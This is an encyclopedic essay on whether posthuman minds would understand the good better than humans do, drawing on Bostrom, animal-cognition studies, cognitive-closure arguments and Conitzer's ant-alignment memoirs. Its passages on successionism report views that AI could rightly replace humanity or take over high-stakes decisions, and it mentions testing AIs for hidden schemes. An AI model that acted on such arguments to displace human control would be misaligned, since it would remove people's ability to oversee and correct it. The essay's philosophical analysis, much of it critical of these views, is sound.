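# Would a posthuman intelligence understand the good better than humans do?

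## The claim, its parts and the terms it uses

A posthuman intelligence is a mind, biological or artificial, with general capacities far beyond those any present human can reach. Some philosophers and futurists argue that such minds may come to exist and may understand what is worth pursuing far better than humans do. If they are right, even the best human ideas about a good life could be severely incomplete. The question belongs mainly to moral philosophy, but it also involves the study of animal minds, the theory of knowledge and, more recently, disputes over how much authority people should give to artificial intelligence (AI).

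The argument is associated with transhumanism, a loose movement whose members hope to use technology to lengthen human lives and enlarge human abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of it in essays he wrote at Oxford. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) observed that chimpanzees cannot grasp human philosophies or ambitions, and suggested that humans may be no better able to grasp what posthumans would care about.

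### The argument in steps

In numbered form, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans understand what is worth pursuing far better than crickets or goldfish do.
2. Greater mental capacity explains the difference.
3. Nothing marks the human level of capacity as the highest possible.
4. Over long periods, much more capable minds may come to exist.
5. So those minds may understand the good far better than humans do.

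Some people who accept this go on to a practical step.

6. Humans should therefore defer to such minds, or make way for them.

Crickets and goldfish are standard illustrations of the gap between human and posthuman intelligence. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) uses a mouse instead, describing a machine whose abilities would dwarf a human's as a human's dwarf a mouse's.

Hardly anyone would dispute that humans know more than goldfish about what is worth pursuing. The argument depends mostly on (2), which attributes this gap to mental capacity. Language might account for much of the gap instead, or the customs and books that each human generation leaves to the next. Even if mental capacity does explain the gap, the conclusion follows only if more capacity keeps bringing more understanding above the human level. Someone could accept that thinking about the good at all takes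 a certain amount of mental capacity and still doubt that having more would add much.

Bostrom relied on biology to support the claim that humans are not at the top. Humans are animals, and he saw no reason to think them any freer of built-in limits than other species. Some animals have sonar or navigate by magnetic fields, which humans cannot do. He also suggested that philosophers may have failed to agree on the big traditional questions because human brains are too weak for this kind of enquiry. That may be so, but philosophers would also have kept disagreeing if some of those questions had no answer, and then a stronger brain would not find one either.

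Premise (4) is modest because it concerns only what may happen over long periods. Bostrom had both enhanced humans and machines in mind. Petersen describes a route through machines alone, in which a machine as intelligent as a human designs a smarter one, which then designs an even smarter one. Either route takes time, so Bostrom put the survival of intelligent life ahead of every other transhumanist aim.

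The conclusion also says "may", so it would hold even if only a few of the capable minds that could exist understood the good better than humans, while the rest were mistaken about it or had no interest in it. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) granted that some posthuman ways of life would be wretched. Anyone who wants to act on the argument needs a stronger claim about how likely better understanding is and which minds would have it.

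### From better understanding to making way

Daniel Faggella founded Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research and has interviewed nearly 1,000 leaders in AI, according to Koetsier in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*. His podcast, *The Trajectory*, covers the politics of advanced AI and the kind of posthuman future people should aim for. Its series *Worthy Successor* is about the posthuman intelligences that would deserve to steer the future. In the tenth episode of that series, *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good* (Faggella, 2025), released on 20 June 2025, he interviewed Peter Singer, the moral philosopher known for his work on animals, global poverty and utilitarian ethics. The two aims in the title are in slight tension, because joy is a good that humans already know, whereas exploring the good makes sense as an aim only if there is more of it to find.

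Two episodes later, in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Faggella talked with the cosmologist Martin Rees, who regards humanity as a stepping stone. The title makes stepping aside depend on consciousness, but a mind could be conscious without understanding the good any better than humans do. Not every guest shares this outlook. The title of the twenty-ninth episode, an interview with the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, calls AI a "deep fake of intelligence".

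Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes Faggella to believe that humans are morally bound to create a species better than themselves and then get out of its way. Shapiro once held a similar view and now rejects it. This position is usually called successionism, the view that it could be right for AI to replace humanity as the holder of the future. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel, who describes successionists as people who think AIs could become humanity's moral superiors and who conclude, moving from (5) to (6), that it is wrong to hold the machines down.

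The move can fail even if (5) is true. Bostrom accepted something close to (5) but opposed replacement. He imagined someone painlessly killing all six billion people then alive and replacing them with six billion similar people. He thought this plainly wrong, and for analogous reasons he wanted existing people to have the chance to become posthuman themselves rather than be replaced by a new population. The blog post *Why I Am Not a Successionist* describes chimps that raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The llamas may well understand the good better than the chimps do, but the post still rejects that kind of succession for humanity. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) raises a different worry, that even the optimistic pictures of life under a benevolent AI leave little room for people to determine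 their own lives.

Deferring is also a smaller concession than making way. A patient can take a doctor's word about a drug and keep the right to refuse it. It is less clear whether humans could keep such a right with a far superior mind. Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would be hard to instruct sensibly, even if it wanted to obey.

Reasons from outside the argument can also support (6). In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), recommends transferring most high-stakes decisions from humans to AI systems (a "handoff") once those systems pass a list of tests. The tests include alignment, which here means good evidence that the systems have no hidden schemes, and skill at philosophy. Adelstein expects AIs to surpass people in virtue, intellect and speed. Speed could be a reason to hand over urgent decisions even to an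 AI that understood the good no better than a thoughtful human does.

### Who counts as posthuman

Bostrom's 2008 essay defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds the most any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three general central capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, and special faculties such as appreciating music, humour or mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to people and events.

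A being needs only one such capacity to count as posthuman, so the class is very mixed. It would include a 300-year-old man in perfect health with an ordinary mind, and a machine that reasoned better than any human but had no ear for music. The man might have gained some wisdom in his extra two centuries, but he is not the kind of being that the comparison with goldfish suggests. The argument about the good depends on cognition in Bostrom's broad sense, and probably on emotion too, since a mind that cannot enjoy anything may lack some of the evidence about what is worth enjoying.

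Posthumans could be transformed humans, who have enhanced themselves or moved their minds into computers, or they could be separate machines. Torres complains that talk of AI successionism hides this difference, because many of those who want posthumans to take over expect to be among them. "Making way" for posthumans means something different to people who hope to become posthuman than to people who will not.

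Living better is another separate matter. Bostrom's 2008 essay is about how well a posthuman life would go for the one who lives it, and Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, disputes the argument that posthumanity would be a more beneficial state. Vaccari could be right about that and (5) could still be true. A posthuman might be miserable despite seeing very clearly what makes a life good, or happy without any special insight into why its life was worth living.

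### The good, and what it is to understand it

The good is what is worth pursuing or having for its own sake. The right is what morality permits or requires. An evening of chamber music is good, but whether someone may break a promise to a sick friend to hear it is a question about the right. Singer, in an interview with Project Syndicate, explained "good" as benefit to conscious beings, either less pain and suffering or richer and more satisfying lives. Others would also count beauty or knowledge as good, whether or not anyone benefits. The argument in (1) to (5) is about the good. Even if a mind knew better than anyone which lives are worth living, that knowledge alone would not make it permissible to push people into them.

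Moral understanding is a grasp of why something is good or right, together with the ability to apply that grasp to new cases. It takes more than true belief. A child whose parents have told her that it is wrong to hurt the cat has a true belief, but if she then torments a frog, she has not understood why it is wrong. The difference matters for (6), because a human who accepted a posthuman's true verdicts on trust would gain true beliefs but might understand no more than before.

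Understanding the good is also different from caring about it. Bentham's Bulldog observes that people often go on doing what they believe to be wrong, and predicts that most would not care much if a superintelligent AI told them that the suffering of wild animals was a big deal. A posthuman mind might likewise understand the good perfectly and do nothing about it. Some philosophers deny that this is possible, because they hold that anyone who really sees why a thing is good must feel some motivation to pursue it.

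What a posthuman intelligence could understand about the good depends on what moral claims are. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Moral anti-realism is the view that no moral claims are true independently of what minds think, feel or choose. On an ideal-observer account, the good is what a suitably informed and rational judge would value. Philosophers still disagree about these views, and some change their minds, as Singer did about moral realism (Hear This Idea, *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas*). Which view one holds affects what one would ask a better mind to do. On a podcast from Forethought, a research group, Adelstein discussed whether people should tell AIs to do what is objectively good or what humans would want on reflection. He leans towards the objective good, and expects both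 instructions to lead to the same result eventually.

The argument can begin without assuming realism. Bostrom uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for a person if she would want to want it were she perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On that theory, some posthuman goods may already be among her values, though she cannot yet appreciate them. Exploring them would then be a way of pursuing her existing values.

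### Four ways of doing better

"Understands the good better" could mean several things, which an ordinary case helps to distinguish. Suppose a woman hears a string quartet, finds it dull and decides that this sort of music is not worth her time.

She might lack relevant facts. Perhaps she doesn't know that the second violinist was ill that night and the players had barely rehearsed, so she was bored by a poor performance. Or she might have the relevant facts but reason badly from them, drawing a conclusion about hundreds of quartets from the two she has heard, both after a long day at work. A friend could correct either mistake in a short conversation.

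A lack of concepts is harder to repair. Nobody has taught her what counterpoint is, the combination of several tunes that each make sense alone. Without the idea she hears a blur, and she cannot wonder whether the four lines fit together well. Once she has it, she can ask new questions about music she already knew. She may also lack acquaintance, which is knowing an experience from having had it. Suppose a new hearing aid lets her hear the violin's highest notes for the first time. She could have read about those notes for years without learning what they sound like.

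In his 2008 essay, Bostrom imagines a person who becomes posthuman and undergoes all four improvements. Early on, the person recalls facts just when they are useful, notices how many beliefs they had never examined, and hears layers of structure in music that they had missed before. By 170, they speak a language suited to thoughts that ordinary humans could not have, and listen to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak. The story illustrates the idea vividly but is weak evidence that greater capacity would bring better judgement, because Bostrom stipulates that each change is an improvement.

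How radical (5) is depends on which of these improvements it involves. If posthumans only knew more facts and reasoned more carefully, their advantage would be like a good doctor's over a patient, but larger, and they could explain at least some of their conclusions to a human who made the effort to follow. If they had new concepts, humans might be able to learn them, as people learn counterpoint, or the concepts might be too complex for a human brain. If they had new kinds of experience, humans would be in the same position as the woman before she got her hearing aid, able to hear the experience described but not to have it.

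## The comparison with crickets, goldfish and chimpanzees

The comparison with animals is an argument by analogy. Humans have far greater mental capacity than simpler animals and also understand far better what is worth pursuing. The inference is that posthumans, with far greater mental capacity than humans, would likewise understand far better than humans what is worth pursuing.

An analogy like this is only as strong as the connection between the feature the cases share and the feature we infer. Someone whose last two spaniels loved swimming can reasonably expect the next one to love it too, because breed affects how a dog behaves. If the dogs shared only the first letter of their names, that would not support the same expectation. In the comparison with animals, the connection is premise (2), that the human advantage comes from greater capacity.

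### What chimpanzees miss

Bostrom wrote that chimpanzees "lack the cognitive wherewithal to understand what it is like to be human", including the subtleties of human relationships, and he suspected that humans are as poorly equipped to imagine posthuman life. He attributed this to a shortage of brainpower. For example, humans cannot visualise a sphere in 200 dimensions, or read every book in the Library of Congress and remember it all. His argument does not depend on posthumans having concepts that no finite sentence in a human language could express.

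These examples suggest a smaller gap than the one between humans and chimpanzees. Mathematicians cannot picture a 200-dimensional sphere, but they can calculate its volume and prove theorems about it. Chimpanzees have no comparable way to compensate for being unable to follow a philosophical argument. If posthuman goods are like the sphere, humans might know a lot about them without being able to imagine them.

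Bostrom's passage is also about knowing what a way of life is like, which is different from knowing how good it is. He connects the two by suggesting that human lives are a tiny fraction of possible lives, and that some of the others may be extremely valuable. That is plausible, but the chimpanzee comparison is not much evidence for it, because it shows only that one species can fail to grasp what another values.

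No human knows what it is like to be a chimpanzee either, and a posthuman might be similarly ignorant about humans. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers an AI that is vastly more intelligent than humans but has no access to what being human is like. He compares it to the philosopher Frank Jackson's example of a brilliant colour scientist who has spent her whole life in black-and-white surroundings and does not know what it is like to see red. Such an AI might understand grief less well than an ordinary widower does.

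### What goldfish can learn

People who find the human advantage in premise (1) too obvious to discuss sometimes underestimate what crickets and goldfish can do. Goldfish remember things for weeks, months and even years, not just three seconds. Culum Brown, an expert on fish cognition at Macquarie University, told Live Science (*Do goldfish really have a 3-second memory?*) that he meets the three-second myth all over the world, though some places say two seconds and others ten. Discover Magazine's *Goldfish May Have Longer Memories Than Just Three Seconds* reports that scientists at the University of Michigan had evidence against the myth in 1966, when their goldfish got better at avoiding electric shocks over several days.

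Goldfish can also learn to drive. In *From fish out of water to new insights on navigation mechanisms*, Givon, Samina and colleagues (2022) put goldfish in a water tank on a motorised platform. A camera tracked the fish, and whenever it was near a wall of the tank and facing outwards, the platform rolled in that direction. To get a food pellet, the fish had to steer across a three-by-four-metre room until the vehicle touched a pink board. All six fish improved with practice, taking more direct routes and getting more pellets.

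The team then checked what the fish had learned. Two fish started from unfamiliar places in the room and still steered efficiently to the board, so they had not just memorised a set of movements. Boards in other colours did not attract them. When the experimenters moved the pink board to the opposite wall, a fish first drove to the old spot and tried it several times from different angles before crossing to the new one. By the third trial it went straight there. In a later experiment, reported in *Whole Body Motor Adaptation in Goldfish Using Fish Operated Vehicle*, researchers rotated the steering so that the vehicle no longer moved in the direction the fish was heading. The fish gradually adjusted, then overcorrected for a while when the steering returned to normal.

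This is impressive for an animal that evolved to swim in ponds, though the room was simple and the board was visible from everywhere in it. Goldfish can also measure how far they have swum. In *Distance estimation in the goldfish (Carassius auratus)*, Sibeaux, Karlsson and colleagues (2022) trained nine goldfish to swim 70 centimetres along a striped tunnel and then turn back for food. At first an experimenter waved at the fish when it was time to turn. After three to five months and about 1,200 trials each, the fish had to judge the distance without this signal, and they swam 74 centimetres on average over 405 test trials. When the stripes were half as wide, the fish greatly overestimated the distance, which suggests they were relying on the passing pattern.

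A goldfish can remember where food was, notice that it is gone and look elsewhere. In all these experiments, it uses these abilities to pursue goals it already had. None of the experiments shows a goldfish reconsidering whether food is worth the trip, and it is hard to imagine one that would.

### What crickets can learn, and whether they feel pain

Crickets also learn better than their reputation suggests. Matsumoto, Matsumoto and Mizunami (2018), in *Signaling Pathways for Long-Term Memory Formation in the Cricket*, describe how their laboratory trains them. The experimenter keeps a cricket without water for three days, then holds a scent near its antennae for three seconds and puts a drop of water to its mouth. After one pairing, the cricket prefers the scent half an hour later but not the next day. Several pairings a few minutes apart produce a memory that lasts for days, and some scent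 memories last a cricket's whole life. Experimenters can use strong salt water as a punishment, because the cricket pulls back from it at once. Ebina and Mizunami (2020), in *Appetitive and aversive social learning with living and dead conspecifics in crickets*, found that crickets can also learn from other crickets what to approach and what to avoid.

Crickets seem to learn only when the reward they get differs from the one they expect. In *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning*, Terao, Matsumoto and Mizunami (2015) taught crickets that a visual pattern meant water, then presented the pattern together with a scent, again followed by water. These crickets did not develop a significant preference for the scent, whereas crickets that had received the pattern and the water separately did. The pattern already predicted the water, so the scent added no information.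 Terao and colleagues think a simple circuit with few elements could compute the difference between expected and actual reward.

It is less certain whether crickets feel anything. In *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* (May 2026), the entomologist Thomas White, the philosopher and biologist Kate Lynch and their colleagues looked for behaviour more flexible than a reflex. They used 80 crickets, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?* Each cricket went through three treatments in random order: five seconds of contact between one antenna and a soldering iron at 65°C, the same contact with a cold iron, and handling alone. Observers then watched ten minutes of film without knowing which treatment the cricket had received. After the hot iron, crickets were more than twice as likely to groom the affected antenna as after the cold one,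 and they spent about four times as long grooming it as after handling alone. Taylor (2025) found that a second cricket species also directs its grooming at the injured antenna.

In Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*, White and Lynch liken the grooming to rubbing a burned hand. But grooming would also protect an insect that felt nothing. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, a 2023 review, lists several other signs of pain in insects and crustaceans, including a willingness to put up with harm to get something else they want. It found no evidence that either group prefers painkillers, which would be a stronger sign.

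If crickets feel pain, they are acquainted with at least one thing that is bad for its own sake. A human can say much more about pain than a cricket can, and knows that other animals suffer too. But it is less clear that the human knows better than a burned cricket how bad the burn is. Premise (1) is still true, but the animals have some understanding of what is good or bad.

### How much brain size explains

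The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to counts by Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues. A honeybee's has just under a million, and the count for a cricket is probably of the same order of magnitude. The zebrafish, a smaller relative of the goldfish, has roughly ten million. On these figures, a human has tens of thousands of times as many neurons as an insect and thousands of times as many as a small fish.

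Neuron counts do not track understanding of the good very well, so these ratios support the analogy less than they seem to. The fish has about ten times as many neurons as the insect, but the goldfish in these experiments did much the same as the cricket, learning where to find something it already wanted. Bostrom located the large difference in understanding between chimpanzees and humans, where the ratio is only about three. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement.

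So either the arrangement of neurons matters more than their number, or much of an animal's capacity depends on something other than its brain. A human child raised without language or teaching would still have billions of neurons but would know no mathematics and very little about the ways people have found to live. Even in goldfish, capacity depends partly on surroundings. *Small-scale environmental enrichment and exercise enhance learning and spatial memory* compared goldfish that had lived for 183 days with toys, plants and a daily current with others from bare tanks. The groups differed in how fast they learned a maze, and the fish from the richer tanks had more cells in the telencephalon, the front part of the brain.

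A defender of premise (2) can reply that culture needs brains that can absorb it. Humans have raised chimpanzees in their homes and taught them signs, but none of those chimpanzees learned to do philosophy. This seems right, so capacity is at least part of the explanation. But it supports a weaker projection, which is that more capable minds could make use of a richer culture. How much better they understood the good would then depend on what that culture contained.

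### More goods, the same goods or different goods

"Humans understand the good better than goldfish do" can mean that humans have access to more goods. Mathematics is an obvious example, and so is music, at least as an art to follow and love. Friendship is less clear-cut. Goldfish are social, and Sibeaux and colleagues housed theirs in groups of two or three for that reason, but keeping company is much less than having a friend who remembers one's past. If humans have gained goods that goldfish lack, posthumans may gain goods that humans lack. This reading supports the argument, provided there are more goods to gain.

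The claim can also mean that humans better understand the goods they share with other animals. Health is good for a goldfish, and a competent keeper knows far more about it than the fish does. The Oxford team, for example, checked their tanks for nitrite and ammonia, which a goldfish cannot do. But much of this is knowledge of means, of how to keep the fish healthy, and the keeper may have no deeper insight than anyone else into why health is worth having. Humans do better on ends when they weigh one good against another. An insect may put up with something harmful to get food, but a human can ask whether the food was worth the harm and decide differently next time. A mind that was even better at this weighing would understand familiar goods better than humans do, so this reading also supports the argument.

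A third possibility is that humans and goldfish have different goods. Mathematics is no part of a good life for a goldfish, so a goldfish that ignores it is not missing anything. If the same is true of humans and posthumans, the posthuman good would be good for posthumans, and humans' inability to grasp it would not count against what humans pursue. Neither would understand *the* good better, because there would be no single good for both to understand.

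In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that he believed any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience if its intellect became as developed as a human's, but he did not think it would be the same conscience as ours. If humans grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees kill drones, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. In this example, morality changes with the way of life while intelligence stays at the human level.

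The philosopher Henry Sidgwick was not convinced. He replied that a superior bee would surely aspire to "a milder solution of the population question". Darwin printed the remark in a footnote to a later edition and doubted it, since humans in many societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. Sidgwick's bee is close to the posthuman of the argument, a creature that has outgrown the morality its way of life gave it. Darwin described what bee-like people would believe, though, and that leaves open whether they would be right. Someone who thinks that killing one's brothers is wrong for any creature that can reflect on it will side with Sidgwick. (The same passage has a part in arguments that evolution undermines moral knowledge altogether.)

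Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson, philosophers influenced by Aristotle, provide a theoretical basis for the different-goods reading. Thompson began with sentences such as "the domestic cat has four legs". This is true even though some cats have three, because it describes the form of life that cats share, and it lets us say that a three-legged cat lacks something. Foot built on this in *Natural Goodness* (2001). An oak needs deep roots, so an oak with shallow ones is defective. A wolf that eats the kill without joining the hunt is also defective, because wolves live by hunting together. She argued that judgements about human virtue have the same structure. Humans depend on being able to trust one another, so a person who breaks promises whenever it suits her has a defect of will.

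If goodness depends on a form of life in this way, a posthuman would have to be judged by its own form of life, if a machine has one at all. Humans could learn no more about how to live from a posthuman's delight in some unimaginable activity than from a wolf's delight in the chase. Foot's theory does allow for a posthuman who is an expert on *human* life, as a good vet is an expert on goldfish. But that expert would understand human goods better than humans do, which is the reading about shared goods again, and the difference between creatures adds nothing to the case.

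Probably no single reading fits every good. Pain looks like a shared bad, if crickets feel it, and mathematics looks like an addition. The pleasure a migrating bird may take in setting off south looks like a good for birds. Anyone who relies on the analogy has to say which goods posthumans would understand better, and not all of the human advantage over goldfish carries over to the comparison between posthumans and humans.

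### Having the concept at all

The most serious weakness of the comparison is that a cricket has no concept of the good, not even a poor one. Foot observed that animals go for the good things they see, whereas humans go for what they see *as* good. A cricket can be wrong about where to find water, and Terao and colleagues showed that crickets learn from the difference between what they expected and what they got. The goldfish that drove to the wrong wall also corrected itself. But these animals only correct predictions about where or when a reward will come. They cannot ask whether the reward is worth having, or suspect that there might be something better that their species has never thought of.

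Humans have a word for whatever is worth pursuing for its own sake, and that word already covers goods that nobody has discovered. They also know that people have been badly wrong about what is worth pursuing. If a posthuman told them that their idea of a good life was impoverished, humans, unlike crickets, could understand the claim and take it seriously, even if they could not follow the reasons.

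Perhaps the step from no concept to some concept could happen again, and there is a further idea that stands to goodness as goodness stands to a drop of water. Humans could not name or describe such an idea, so it is hard to rule out. But it would be strange support for conclusion (5). If posthumans had replaced the idea of the good with another one, they would understand something that humans do not, but showing that this something was the good would take a further argument. If the new idea was still an idea of what is worth pursuing, humans would already have a rough version of it.

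This makes a repeat of the original step look doubtful, but it leaves plenty of room for smaller ones. Someone who can count sheep has the concept of number but may be far from understanding calculus. A six-year-old has some concept of a good life but cannot yet see what her grandmother gets out of tending the same garden for forty years. She is in some ways a better model for adult humans than the goldfish is, because she has the concept and can find out that she was wrong, yet still misses a great deal. Her position is more hopeful than theirs, though, because she will grow up, and they cannot simply wait to become posthuman.

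Conitzer considers whether humans might be better placed than ants because there is not much further for intelligence to go. One version of this idea is that human intelligence is already near a peak, which he finds implausible given how recently humans appeared. Another is that language and culture allow humans to keep extending their understanding, so that nothing important is permanently out of reach. He finds this more plausible but sees no grounds for confidence in it, and he cites quantum physics as evidence against it because the theory still resists intuitive understanding a century after its development. Yet physicists use the theory every day and agree on its predictions, which suggests, like Bostrom's sphere, that humans can know a lot about things they cannot picture. It is harder to say whether the same is true of goods, because some people think that one has to appreciate a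 good to know it.

### Humans in the service of ants

The analogy also bears on how a less capable creature could get a more capable one to act on its behalf. Conitzer puts humans in the more capable role. He supposes that ants had somehow aligned humans with their interests, so that humans did what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. He then writes seven short "memoirs" by people living under different versions of this arrangement.

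In one scenario, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. These humans have no science, and when a disease strikes, they carry on with their tasks while the colonies die. In another, humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they farm them and release each one next to a colony to spear it. The ants could not have foreseen this, because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

Other versions put tighter limits on what humans may do. In one, humans may study in their spare time, and they identify the fungus that is killing the ants but go on building bridges. In another, they may only give the ants information, and they tell them where food is but cannot explain infection. In a third, they may act only in ways the ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

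In these stories the ants lose out because they lack facts and means, not because their goals are wrong. They want their colonies to survive, the humans agree that this is what they want, and a drug would have secured it. If posthumans exceeded humans only in facts and means, humans could set the ends and would mainly need to avoid being too specific about the methods. The anteater farms show that this is difficult, but it does not require posthumans to understand the good any better.

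Conitzer's last two memoirs are about goals. In the sixth, the ant hill is sacred, and humans may do anything to protect it except change it. They fill Mars with laboratories, make plans to move the Earth when the sun changes, and keep the ants exactly as they are. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills. In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has decided, amid some controversy, to send ants through space at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster.

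The joke's point is that goals a creature sets from a narrow standpoint either stay narrow or need someone else to interpret them, and the interpreter may end up doing most of the choosing. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since ants that could understand space travel would have to be very different from ants. The Council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain. It may well have something to measure, since *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia* reports lasting pain-like responses in one ant species. But that policy would rest on a human theory of what is good for ants.

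Unlike the ants, humans can allow for their own ignorance when they give instructions. For example, they can ask a more capable mind to look for goods they have not thought of and to check with them before acting. This helps only if they can understand at least some of what it reports, and Conitzer's stories give reasons to worry that they could not.

Conitzer admits that the analogy is strained. Ants could never have brought about such a situation, and humans and ants both evolved, whereas people build AI. He also assumes that the ants stay ants and that the humans they represent keep roughly the brains they have now. Bostrom would drop that assumption, since he wanted people to become posthuman themselves. He saw that someone who changed enough might no longer be the same person, which is a version of the Council's problem. But he thought people could greatly expand their capacities without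 ceasing to exist, much as an education can transform someone's intellectual life without turning her into someone else.

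## Whether some goods lie beyond human comprehension

A six-year-old who cannot see the point of her grandmother's garden will probably see it when she is older. But perhaps no human could ever understand some posthuman goods, however long she lived and however patiently someone explained them. Several philosophers have argued that human minds have permanent limits of this sort. Most of them were thinking about science and consciousness, so applying their arguments to the good requires some care.

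### The case for permanent limits

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that there may be aspects of reality that humans could never conceive of. According to Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, Nagel held that ordinary adults can conceive of things that people with a permanent mental age of nine cannot, and he imagined higher beings who exceed ordinary adults by a similar distance. A person with a permanent mental age of nine would be right to think that some truths are beyond anyone like him. General relativity is one of them, and it would still be true if no cleverer people had ever existed.

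Like the six-year-old, a permanent nine-year-old already has some concept of a good life, so his case only modestly supports the idea of incomprehensible goods. He will never understand relativity theory, but he knows about friendship, music and being comforted when he is ill, so understanding goods may take less intelligence than understanding physics. He misses out on some goods, such as the pleasure of finding a difficult proof, but still has most of what makes a life worth living.

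The philosopher Colin McGinn defined the idea of a permanent limit on understanding in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. Closure is relative to a type of mind, so a monkey may be able to grasp what a rat cannot. It also has no bearing on what is real. Electrons exist even though monkeys presumably cannot form the concept of one.

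A mind can recognise a problem and still be unable to grasp its solution. McGinn describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. Such a mind might well wonder why solid things are solid, but it could never explain this because it could not think about atoms. McGinn thinks humans are in this position with consciousness. They know that the brain produces it, but introspection does not reveal how conscious states depend on the brain, and he thinks that studying the brain does not either.

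A similar argument about goods is hard to build. McGinn starts from a recognized fact that nobody can explain, but goods that humans could not conceive of might give us no such fact to notice. The long disagreements among philosophers that Bostrom pointed to are too ambiguous to serve as the starting point instead.

Humans might not even be able to ask the right question. McGinn, in *Interrogative Closure*, compares them to a child who asks why Tuesday doesn't follow Sunday. There may be a sensible thought behind the question, but the child has worded it so badly that nobody can answer it, and she does not notice. "What is the meaning of life?" could be a question like that. This is impossible to rule out but also hard to support, because people could say the same of any question they found difficult.

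The linguist Noam Chomsky reaches a similar conclusion from biology. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014), he observes that the genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. He expects mental capacities to work the same way, so whatever lets humans understand some things will put others out of reach. He calls questions within human range "problems" and questions outside it "mysteries", but what counts as a mystery depends on the organism. Rats never learn a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, because they have no concept of a prime. Another intelligence might find human mysteries as easy as humans find that maze.

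If Chomsky is right, human understanding has limits, but his argument does not establish where they are or that anything of value lies beyond them. A limit on inborn ability also does not always limit what people can find out. Chomsky notes that humans lack the navigational abilities of ants and bees but can sometimes match them with instruments.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses being unable to produce a true theory of something with having the true theory but being unable to make intuitive sense of it. Their example of a theory that works even though people can't grasp it intuitively is quantum mechanics. Chomsky gives a similar account of gravity. Isaac Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, but his theory worked, and later scientists settled for understanding their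 theories rather than the world itself.

The objection is strong for physics but weaker for goods. Suppose posthumans devote themselves to an activity whose appeal no human can see, and human scientists learn to predict exactly which versions of it posthumans will prize. The scientists would have an accurate theory of what posthumans value, but they would not understand why the activity was good, if it was. Lacking an intuition in physics is arguably just lacking a feeling, but seeing the appeal of a good may be part of understanding it.

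### Brackets and machines

In computer science, the finite-state machine is an exact model of a permanent limit. It reads a string of symbols one at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. Each symbol either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts the string.

Suppose we want a machine that accepts a string of brackets only when they balance, so it accepts `(())` and rejects `(()`. Take a machine with three states and run it separately on four strings: the empty string, `(`, `((` and `(((`. Since there are more strings than states, at least two of the strings must leave the machine in the same state. Say these are `(` and `(((`. Adding one closing bracket to each produces `()`, which balances, and `((()`, which does not. The machine was in the same state before it read the last bracket, so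 it ends in the same state and either accepts both strings or rejects both, which is wrong for one of them.

The argument works whichever two strings lead to the same state, because we can always add just enough closing brackets to balance the shorter one. It also works for any number of states, because a machine with *n* states must end in the same state for at least two of the *n* + 1 strings that contain from zero to *n* opening brackets. Adding states lets a machine handle deeper nesting, but it will always fail at some depth.

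Now we give the machine a stack, a pile of tokens that it can add to or take from only at the top. It adds a token for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. It accepts the string if it never has to take a token from an empty pile and the pile is empty at the end. If the pile can grow without limit, this small change in design lets the machine handle any depth of nesting, which no number of extra states could do.

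Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, uses results of this kind to argue that humans will fail to comprehend some of the explanations a superintelligent AI could give. The proof supports this only loosely, because it depends on unlimited depth. No brain or computer has unlimited memory, so a posthuman would also fail at some depth. Yampolskiy accepts that people might belong to the same class of machine as a superintelligence if they had infinite time, but argues that the gap would still be enormous in practice. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and he imagines a machine that holds a trillion.

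People can also use paper to keep track of nested structures. Few listeners can follow "the letter the clerk the manager hired lost arrived" at first hearing, but it is easy to work out on paper who hired whom. Paper can also serve as the stack for matching brackets. Humans understand the rule for unlimited nesting, even though nobody could check a string of a trillion brackets by eye. The model is about sorting strings correctly, which is different from understanding the pattern in them, and nobody has shown that any good has a structure like nested brackets.

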